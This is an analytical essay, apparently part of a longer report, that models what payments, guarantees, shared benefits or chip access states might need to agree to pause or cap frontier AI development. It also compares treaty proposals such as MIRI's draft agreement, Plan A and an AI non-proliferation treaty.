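Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one, losing control would be bad enough that the state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. The lower threshold is

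**(a / r)(1 − e^(−r/u)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1**

Here a is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well. The risk of catastrophe from racing, r, is 15%, and u measures uncertainty about what the technology requires. The higher threshold has the same form, with a(1 − r) replacing a and e^(r/u) − 1 replacing 1 − e^(−r/u).

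Suppose that a is 1, u is 0.1, and the leader's capability advantage is also 0.1. If both states pause, the leader wins 73% of the time. With these values, the formula multiplies the rival's chance of winning by 5.18 and subtracts 1. The leader therefore accepts a mutual pause once the harm from losing control reaches 5.18 × 0.269 − 1, or about 0.39 times the value of a safe win. The follower accepts once the harm reaches 5.18 × 0.731 − 1, or about 2.79 times that value.

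The follower holds out for longer because it would probably lose if both sides developed carefully. Racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. Racing against a follower that pauses raises the leader's chance only from 73% to 92%, and exposes the leader to a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Now let losing control be exactly as bad as a safe win is good, a cost of 1. These are the payoffs:

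| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Both race (P) | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The leader has no temptation to race, but its exposure is 0.19, so it will pause only if it is at least 69% confident that the follower will too. The follower has a temptation of about 0.17 and an exposure of about 0.14. A payment worth 0.17 of a safe win would stop the follower from racing, but inspecting the leader's laboratories would not.

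That one payment can also solve the leader's problem. Because the follower's temptation is larger than its exposure, a payment slightly above 0.17 makes pausing its best choice whatever the leader does. A leader that knows this can be far more than 69% confident that the follower will pause. The leader would still gain after making the payment, since a mutual pause is worth 0.26 more to it than a mutual race. A payment of 0.15 would be too small, because it would leave the follower in a game of chicken.

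The follower would sign this agreement without a payment, since it prefers a mutual pause (0.27) to a mutual race (0.08). The payment serves only to stop it from cheating afterwards, which monitoring can also do. If the leader resumes racing when it catches the follower in time, a 47% chance of timely detection removes the incentive to cheat. A 25% chance lowers the payment needed from 0.17 to about 0.08, provided the follower trusts the leader to pause.

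What each state needs changes as the cost of losing control rises:

| Cost of losing control | What the leader needs | What the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 if it is certain of the follower, up to 0.23 if it has no trust | 0.24 |
| 1 | 69% confidence | 0.17 |
| 2 | 37% confidence | 0.07 if it is certain of the leader, up to 0.13 if it has no trust |
| 3 | 17% confidence | 86% confidence |
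| 5 | Nothing | 32% confidence |

Only the fourth row is a Trust world, in which all each state needs is assurance that the other will pause. In the last row, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, so the follower can rely on that pause and the result is Safe Harmony.

Subversion appears when the leader is further ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the leader pauses even if the follower races, so the follower races. This is the suasion game that Martin found in Western export controls. The follower would stop for about 0.09, and its stopping is worth 0.37 to the leader, so a payment between those amounts would benefit both.

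In Gan's model, the weaker state also has the larger temptation to break out of a pause, because a breakout would bring either state full control and the weaker one has a smaller share to lose. If the stronger state has 55% of control and the weaker has 45%, the weaker state's temptation is 0.88 and the stronger state's is 0.52, on a scale where survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. The agreement lasts until month 18.9 when shares are equal, but fails at month 10.8 with a 55–45 split and at month 2.9 with a 60–40 split.

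A modest payment repairs much of the damage. In the 55–45 case, a payment of 0.18 from the leader to the follower, forfeited if the follower breaks out, would make the agreement last until about month 18.

The amounts in Roussel and colleagues' model depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. In the case with a cost of 1, doubling the uncertainty about the technology cuts the follower's price from 0.17 to 0.02. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the price falls to 0.06. The model also sets both the risk a racing state accepts and the speed it gains at 15%. A state that could gain speed without adding much risk would ask for more.

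### When the leader needs the concession

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach the opposite conclusion about who might have to pay. Their report is about devices built into AI chips that would let states prove how they use them. An appendix models an agreement between two powers that is worth 1 to each. Losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, and a safe win is worth v. A state prefers the agreement if

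**v × (1 − q) × (its chance of winning the race) < 1**

Aarne and Petrie set v at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, q, at 10% in their main example. Racing is then worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74% chance of winning. They suggest that if a leader is too far ahead to want the agreement, the follower could offer concessions to persuade it to join.

The size of the concession depends heavily on v. The agreement is worth 1 to each state. If v is 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so it needs a concession of 0.08. If v is 2, it expects 1.44 and needs 0.44. The follower, with a 20% chance, then expects only 0.36 from racing, so it gains 0.64 from the agreement, which is more than the leader needs. Once v passes about 2.2, the two states together expect more from racing than from the agreement, and the follower cannot offer enough to keep the leader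 from racing.

A higher risk lowers the price. With v at 1.5, a chance of catastrophe above 33% makes the agreement better than racing even for a state that is sure to win. (The appendix prints this threshold as 1/v, which would be 67%, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/v.)

Aarne and Petrie chose a v of 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that v would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued every extra piece of territory or wealth equally, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports a low v, arguing that states would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

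Suppose each state values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that each extra piece adds less than the last. A leader with an 80% chance of winning everything would then accept a guaranteed 64% instead, and a follower with a 20% chance would accept 4%. That leaves 32% to bargain over, before either state counts the risk of catastrophe. The leader would still reject an equal split, so the follower would have to give up 14 percentage points of its half. If both states valued every piece equally, the leader would demand 80%, the follower would demand 20%, and nothing would be left to bargain over.

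The two models differ on which state needs the inducement, mainly because they assume different agreements. Under a mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader keeps its lead and will probably win. Under Aarne and Petrie's agreement, both states get the same, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing.

Changing only that assumption reverses the result. In Roussel and colleagues' case with a cost of 1, replacing the mutual pause with an equal agreement worth 0.5 to each state gives the leader a temptation of 0.15, because it can still get 0.65 by racing alone. The follower can get only 0.44 by racing alone, so it has no temptation, but it needs 69% confidence in the leader. The leader now needs a payment and the follower needs assurance, in almost the same amounts as before.

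Differing beliefs can also reverse which state needs the larger payment. Each state's needs depend on its own estimate of the cost of losing control, so the leader's and follower's entries in the earlier table can come from different rows. A leader that puts the cost at 0.2 needs a small payment, while a follower that puts it at 3 needs only assurance.

Real proposals fall between the two kinds of agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects states' incentives at signing to depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state. He puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He assumes an agreement that caps the computing power used in training, which he notes would not stop progress because data and algorithms would keep improving.

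A follower might catch up under a cap, whereas a complete freeze would preserve the gap. A leader that expected the follower to catch up would want a larger inducement for a long cap than for a short one. The follower would need a smaller inducement for a long cap, since it would have less reason to cheat if it could close the gap legally.

### States far from the frontier

A state with little chance of winning has little to gain by racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model with a cost of 1, the follower's temptation rises from 0.07 when the two states are level to about 0.17 at a capability gap of 0.1, then falls to 0.08 at a gap of 0.3 and 0.01 at a gap of 0.5. The state furthest behind will still race if nobody pays it, because it has almost no chance of winning by being careful, but a very small payment is enough to stop it.

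A state can charge for more than resisting its own temptation to build frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, starts from the view that the world cannot risk a single breakout by anyone, anywhere. If that is right, every state that could host a secret data centre could demand payment for agreeing not to.

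Suppose a country outside the agreement adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and a leading state considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. The country's signature is then worth 0.009 of a safe win to the leading state, and the country could ask for that much even if it would sign for a tenth of it. A hundred such countries could together ask for about 0.9 of a safe win, more than five times what the follower needed in the worked case.

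The other states cannot easily threaten to go ahead without a holdout when the deal is meant to include every state. The draft treaty gives its members some leverage, because only they could own advanced AI chips or the means to make them. A country that stayed out would lose access to the technology it was threatening to misuse, so it could not demand as large an inducement.

Distant states may also have a real claim to compensation, because a ban would take away any cheap medicines, software or growth they expect from AI that others build. Suppose a country has no chance of winning but would receive 30% of the value of a safe win by either leading state. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race between the leading states is worth 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × C to this country, where C is its loss if the leading states lose control. If C is 1, the race is worth 0.105, so the country needs compensation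 of 0.105 to be as well off under a ban. If C is above 1.7, it prefers the ban even without compensation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to join. It also describes a scheme under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, avoiding exclusion from their markets could give a small country a stronger reason to sign than any payment it could extract.

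Middle powers have more to bargain with than a refusal to sign. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that they cannot match the United States or China across all the technologies AI requires, but need enough bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the same predicament and advises countries that align with a superpower to use their location, markets and energy to obtain investment, preferential access or technology transfer.

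That advice concerns access to AI, but the same assets would also give countries leverage in talks about a ban. A country with no frontier programme to give up could still ask for a share of the gains if it supplies power to foreign data centres, because the leading states need its cooperation.

### Why these amounts do not convert into money

The dollar value of 0.17 of a safe win depends on how much the win is worth. If winning were worth one year of the $17.1–25.6 trillion in global gains that the RAND report cited, the follower would need a payment of about $2.9–4.4 trillion. If it were worth ten years of those gains, the payment would be ten times as large. Even $2.9 trillion is more than 600 times the estimated cost of the reactors promised to North Korea.

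Such figures also omit most of the value of winning in the models, which includes military supremacy and security from a rival, because these have no market price. A government may also refuse to trade security for money. If it thought no amount of money could make up for being second, a payment calculated at 0.17 of the value of a safe win would fail.

The payer does not know the recipient's price either, and the recipient has no reason to reveal it. In the worked case, the follower's price could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26, depending on how bad it thinks losing control would be. If the leader thinks every price in that range is equally likely, and gains 0.26 from a mutual pause, its best single offer is 0.13, which the follower accepts half the time. A follower that needs 0.17 refuses, and the two states race even though a payment of 0.17 would have left both better off.

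Asking governments what they need would not help much, because they can gain by exaggerating. In the model in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen 2012), cooperation leaves some states more dependent on their partners than others, and only the state itself knows how dependent it will be. A state that this dependence makes vulnerable should receive compensation, because its partner could later demand better terms. But a state that is not vulnerable also gains by claiming to be. It may receive a payment if its partner is not vulnerable, and it avoids making one if its partner is.

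The problem remains even if the agreement is enforceable, payments cost nothing to make and the joint gains are very large. In some cases the more vulnerable state pays the less vulnerable one. Urpelainen's examples include the 1983–85 attempt to build a joint European fighter aircraft. West Germany wanted an equal partnership, and France would not agree without a substantial side payment, partly because it feared the Germans would take the technology and compete for export orders. Nobody could say how likely that was, and the two governments never agreed on terms.

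States would have reason to make the same claims about frontier AI. A government that closes its laboratories may lose researchers and experience that it could not quickly replace. It can exaggerate this loss because it knows better than its rival how long a restart would take. Urpelainen doubts that vulnerable states could prove their vulnerability by making a sacrifice, because less vulnerable states generally find policy changes easier to make. An international organization could prevent later demands for new terms only if states could hand the relevant decisions over to it completely.

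Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, finds that when each side has private information, side payments allow a policy better suited to local conditions but also create conflict that delays agreement. Under some conditions, ruling out payments is more efficient.

Payments also affect whom governments send to negotiate. In Harstad (2008), *Do Side Payments Help?*, each side appoints a negotiator who values the deal less than it does, because a reluctant negotiator can bargain for more. The price a delegation names may therefore depend more on who is in the delegation than on what the government would accept. When both sides appoint such negotiators, they reach too few agreements.

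According to Harstad, side payments do harm when the parties are similar, the uncertainty is large and the deal is typically very valuable. That description fits two closely matched AI rivals well, but it fits a leader and a distant follower less well. If the follower would otherwise refuse to take part, a payment may be necessary even though it provokes bargaining.

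## What form the inducement should take

Two inducements worth the same amount to a government can have different effects because they change different payoffs. In the RAND model of the race, suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and both countries lose 10 if either accelerates. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues' formulas then give R = 60, T = 74, P = 50 and S = 26, so temptation is 14 and exposure is 24.

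| Form of inducement | What it changes | What it takes in this example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for as long as a state restrains | Raises R and S | 14 | Exposure of 10 |
| Guarantee paid only if the rival cheats | Raises S | 24 | Temptation of 14 |
| Shared inspection, and money to run it | Raises confidence and speeds up the response to cheating | Less than a 42% chance that AGI arrives before the victim responds | Doubt about whether the rival will comply |
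| Promise that the winner will share | Lowers T and raises S | A transfer of 23.3 | Exposure of 10 |

A guarantee alone does not work here, because a country that trusts its rival still gets 74 by racing and only 60 by restraining. But it can supplement a payment. A payment of 14 with a guarantee of 10 would remove the need for trust, just as a payment of 24 would, but would cost less if neither country cheats.

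### Paying for restraint or sharing the winnings

Paying each country 14 costs 28, and the money has to come from outside because equal payments between two rivals cancel out. A promise to share needs no outside funder. The country that reaches AGI first would give the other 23.3, which cuts the gap between first and second place from 80 to about 33. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. With the smaller gap, that increase is worth only 10, the same as the shared cost, so a country no longer gains by accelerating alone.

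In this model AGI arrives even if both countries are cautious, so the winner will eventually have to pay the other country the promised 23.3. Two equal countries are each as likely to pay as to receive it, so the promise costs them nothing on average. A leader with a 70% chance of winning a cautious race would expect to lose about 9.3 overall, and might want something in return for signing.

The winner also has to keep its promise when the loser may be unable to enforce it. If a country thinks the winner is only 50% likely to pay, the promised transfer has to double to 46.7. Paying that much would leave the winner with 53.3 and the loser with 66.7, which gives the winner a strong reason to break its promise. If confidence in the promise falls below about 58%, any transfer large enough to remove the temptation would leave the loser better off than the winner.

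Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons bears on whether the winner's promise to share is believable. If a nuclear-armed loser would keep enough power to enforce the promise, it is believable, but winning is also worth less and sharing is less necessary. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, sharing would matter most and the promise would be hardest to believe.

Sharing also cannot make the countries prefer a ban in this example. Relative to a world without AGI, a ban is worth 0 to each country and a mutual race is worth 50. Sharing only moves value from one racer to the other, so the average stays at 50 and both would still rather race. A promise to share is therefore better suited to a slowdown than to a ban.

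### When to pay

A large advance payment may persuade a state to sign, but it does little to make it comply. The state keeps the money whether it restrains or races, so all four payoffs rise by the same amount and the temptation to race is still 14.

Instalments that stop when inspectors find cheating work better, because a recipient who cheats loses the remaining payments. But enough money has to remain at stake for as long as the temptation to cheat lasts. If the payer spreads 14 over ten years, at 1.4 a year, only 2.8 is left to lose after eight years, while the temptation may still be 14.

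Payments with no end date can achieve this. If a government values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment this year, and inspectors catch cheating within a year, 1.56 a year is enough, because whenever the government cheats, it loses future payments worth 14 to it. If inspectors need three years, the government collects two more payments before they stop, so the yearly payment must rise to 1.92. Better inspection therefore reduces the payment needed and also makes restraint safer.

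A benefit that the payer can switch off, such as remote access to an AI model, works like a payment made in daily instalments. It also leaves the recipient dependent on the payer, who can threaten to switch it off in an unrelated dispute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, and urges other countries to develop advanced AI together before their dependence deepens.

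The payer may also withdraw the benefit for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to ordering export controls on Anthropic's Claude. The administration feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. A foreign government that had accepted access to Claude as its reward for restraint could have lost that access without breaking any promise.

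A recipient that sees a 20% chance of such a loss would need a benefit of 17.5 instead of 14. The payer could reduce that doubt by agreeing to suspend the benefit only after joint inspectors report a violation, although a recipient that cheated would then keep the benefit for longer.

### Benefits that make a breakout easier

Chips are an obvious inducement for a government that wants AI, but they can also increase its temptation to race. Suppose a country's temptation is 14, and a cash payment of 14 would be enough to offset it. The country instead receives chips worth 14 to it, a benefit it would lose by cheating. If the chips also raise its chance of being first in a solo race from 80% to 85%, its temptation grows to 18, so the chips are worth 4 too little.

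More computing power also gives the other side less time to respond. In Gan's model, donated chips that cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 8 would raise the minimum required detection rate by half.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the draft treaty mentioned earlier, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It accepts part of this risk by letting members keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing models. Its commentary concedes that a country could then quickly break the agreement and resume development, whereas if the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

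To limit the danger, the draft requires members to keep all but small groups of chips in monitored facilities. An unmonitored group could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Access to a model on the supplier's computers is safer, since the recipient never holds the chips or a copy of the model. But if a model can do much of the work of AI research, access to it could speed up a secret programme too. According to the draft's commentary, inspectors would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Medicines, electricity or trade concessions would add less to a recipient's ability to race, which is the condition Jervis put on gifts to a rival.

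### What current proposals offer

The main proposals for limiting frontier AI do not offer the United States or China money to stop. They include MIRI's draft and Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an AI counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Separate work on benefit sharing covers how more countries could gain from AI.

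| Proposal | Offer | Recipient | Condition | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Inspection of the rival | United States and China | Limits on training and research | Assurance |
| MIRI's draft | Security and supervised AI infrastructure | Other states | Joining and accepting the limits | Payment, with penalties for outsiders |
| Plan A | Audits of the rival and a narrower gap between them | United States and China | A shared ceiling on AI capabilities and open research | Assurance and enforcement |
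| Plan A | Data centres, access to AI and a share of its wealth | Other states | Following the rules | Payment |
| Belfield | Advanced chips | States that import them | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Payment, with denial as the penalty |
| Benefit sharing | Resources, access or profits | Mainly poorer countries | No restraint, unless an agreement adds it | Aid |

### MIRI's draft agreement

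The draft relies on the US and Chinese governments both being frightened enough to want a halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for runs above 10²² and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The members of its executive council, initially the two superpowers, would fund the regular budget, so they would pay for assurance rather than pay each other.

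This fits an assurance game, but the paper acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It also lists the loss of America's technological lead among the costs and offers the United States nothing specific in return. If either government is below its crossover probability, inspection would help only by making cheating easier to punish.

Other states get both rewards and threats. In a later post, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, and giving poorer members technical help and a smaller share of the costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. The coalition would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, partly so that a state outside the agreement would have to pay more to hire them.

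Part of this reward is access to AI chips, which many countries can already buy. The coalition would close that market to outsiders and give members supervised access. A country could therefore be better off joining than staying out, but still worse off than before the agreement. The advantage over staying out may be enough to persuade it to sign, but does not compensate it for the growth it expected from more advanced AI.

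The threat works because the chip supply chain is narrow. According to MIRI, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI processors. China is trying to replace these suppliers but is progressing slowly. But the coalition would need the supplier countries to cooperate, and they could ask for inducements of their own.

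### Plan A

In Plan A, inspectors would first locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. AI companies would keep training new models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The companies would also publish their research methods, which would help other companies and countries catch up.

That openness is a large benefit to the follower, though the plan does not call it a payment. In the RAND example, the temptation to accelerate would disappear if catching up made second place worth 67 instead of 20. The follower would not have to trust a winner to share later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China, which is behind, would gain from what amounts to an enforced tie.

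The burden of a deal falls on the leader, and Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want one because it is ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gives Americans three reasons to sign anyway. Racing could lead to losing control of AI, let a few people use it to take power, or start a third world war. These risks make racing less attractive only to officials who believe in at least one of them.

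He now thinks it might have been better to propose that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. That could reduce China's temptation without a payment, at least until China had less American work left to copy.

Plan A is also meant to protect each side if the deal collapses. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a new race could be much faster than the old one. To make a new race restart from roughly where the old one stopped, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, either through built-in switches or because the centres stand in a third country. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

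*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, objects that this gives each country the power to cripple the other's economy. A country that depended less on AI chips might gain by destroying everyone's, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason. Experts might also disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way, whereas nuclear early-warning systems can detect a missile launch. The critique adds that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying chips.

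The plan's proponents reply that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and they invite proposals for stronger institutions. The objection still matters for the choice of inducement, because a device that reduces a state's exposure to a secret AI project also exposes it to sabotage, which a government might reasonably fear more.

Under the plan, other governments would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because other countries could do little with AI on their own. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, where he expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain for technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of industrial profits. His case is stronger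 for countries that make essential equipment, since the plan depends on controlling the supply of chips.

### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Under the nuclear treaty, a few states may keep their weapons and the rest are expected not to build any. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, describes access to civilian nuclear power as a sort of compensation for the states without weapons.

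In Belfield's version, the inducement is access to advanced chips instead of nuclear power. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. Belfield points out that the goods controlled by nuclear suppliers each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Withholding chips should therefore be more effective than withholding nuclear equipment, at least until new suppliers appear.

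This proposal asks importing countries to regulate frontier AI rather than give it up, so they should need a smaller reward than they would for accepting a ban. The reward is access to advanced chips, which is riskier to offer than nuclear power because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a frontier model. Belfield proposes registering the chips, auditing who holds them and eventually building controls into the hardware. Access to chips is little inducement to a country that can make enough advanced chips for itself.

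### Benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up international access to AI's benefits. Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary divides these efforts into sharing resources, access and profits. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) starts from the concern that billions of people, especially in poorer regions, could miss out on these benefits.

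These aims do not require the recipient to forgo anything. If every country receives the same benefits, a state that races loses none of them. To turn the aid into an inducement, donors would have to withhold it from states that break the rules, which would leave some of the people it was meant for without help.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion that sharing could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the global market. A supplier that profits from providing access is more likely to keep its promise, but for the same reason it may hesitate to cut off a customer that cheats.

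### How long payments must last

Plan A and MIRI's draft both require restraint for years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a Plan A supporter who hopes to spread development over "maybe a decade or so". MIRI thinks a halt could last for decades. The recipient may be tempted to defect throughout that time, so the payer needs to know what would end the agreement.

In a July 2026 paper on exit conditions, Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its restrictions would no longer be needed. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

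If everyone knows when the limits will end, AI developers can use the last years to prepare for a new race. Fixed-term payments would run out at the same time, so a recipient would have the least to lose by cheating just when it was best prepared to race. The payer could continue the payments into the next phase, or hold back a large sum until the end, though the recipient would then have to trust the payer to hand it over.

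Ending the agreement when certain conditions are met avoids a known deadline, but the payer can't tell how much it is promising. Payment may also affect how governments judge the conditions. Finke warns that someone might work to keep an agreement in place after AI had become safe to develop. A government paid only while the limits lasted would have a reason to do so, and the payer would have a reason to declare the conditions met too early. An organization that judged safety should therefore have no control over the payments.

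Finke expects negotiators to raise the limit on training in steps. Payments could fall at each step, because the recipient would be giving up less. But a higher limit might also put the recipient closer to a breakout and make cheating more attractive. The payer would have to recalculate the temptation at every step rather than cut payments automatically.

He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A payer that gave a year's benefits in advance could therefore lose about eight months' worth to a state that gave notice immediately. Under MIRI's proposal, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large groups of chips. That protects the other members better, but it may make a cautious government less willing to join.

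### What governments have offered so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered another a benefit in return for forgoing frontier AI. The closest to a possible bargain was in 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. A trade of chips for safety commitments could have combined the two, but the United States did not accept one.

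American politics has since made such a trade harder. A Fudan University commentary on the 2026 meeting between the two countries' leaders describes continuing pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls. Before the meeting, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to build their own models. Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at only 5–20%.

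Governments do offer each other help with AI, but for a different purpose. A partnership statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises cooperation on investment, data centres and AI models, and wider access to computing power, as ways to speed up innovation and share prosperity. A partner therefore benefits by developing more AI.
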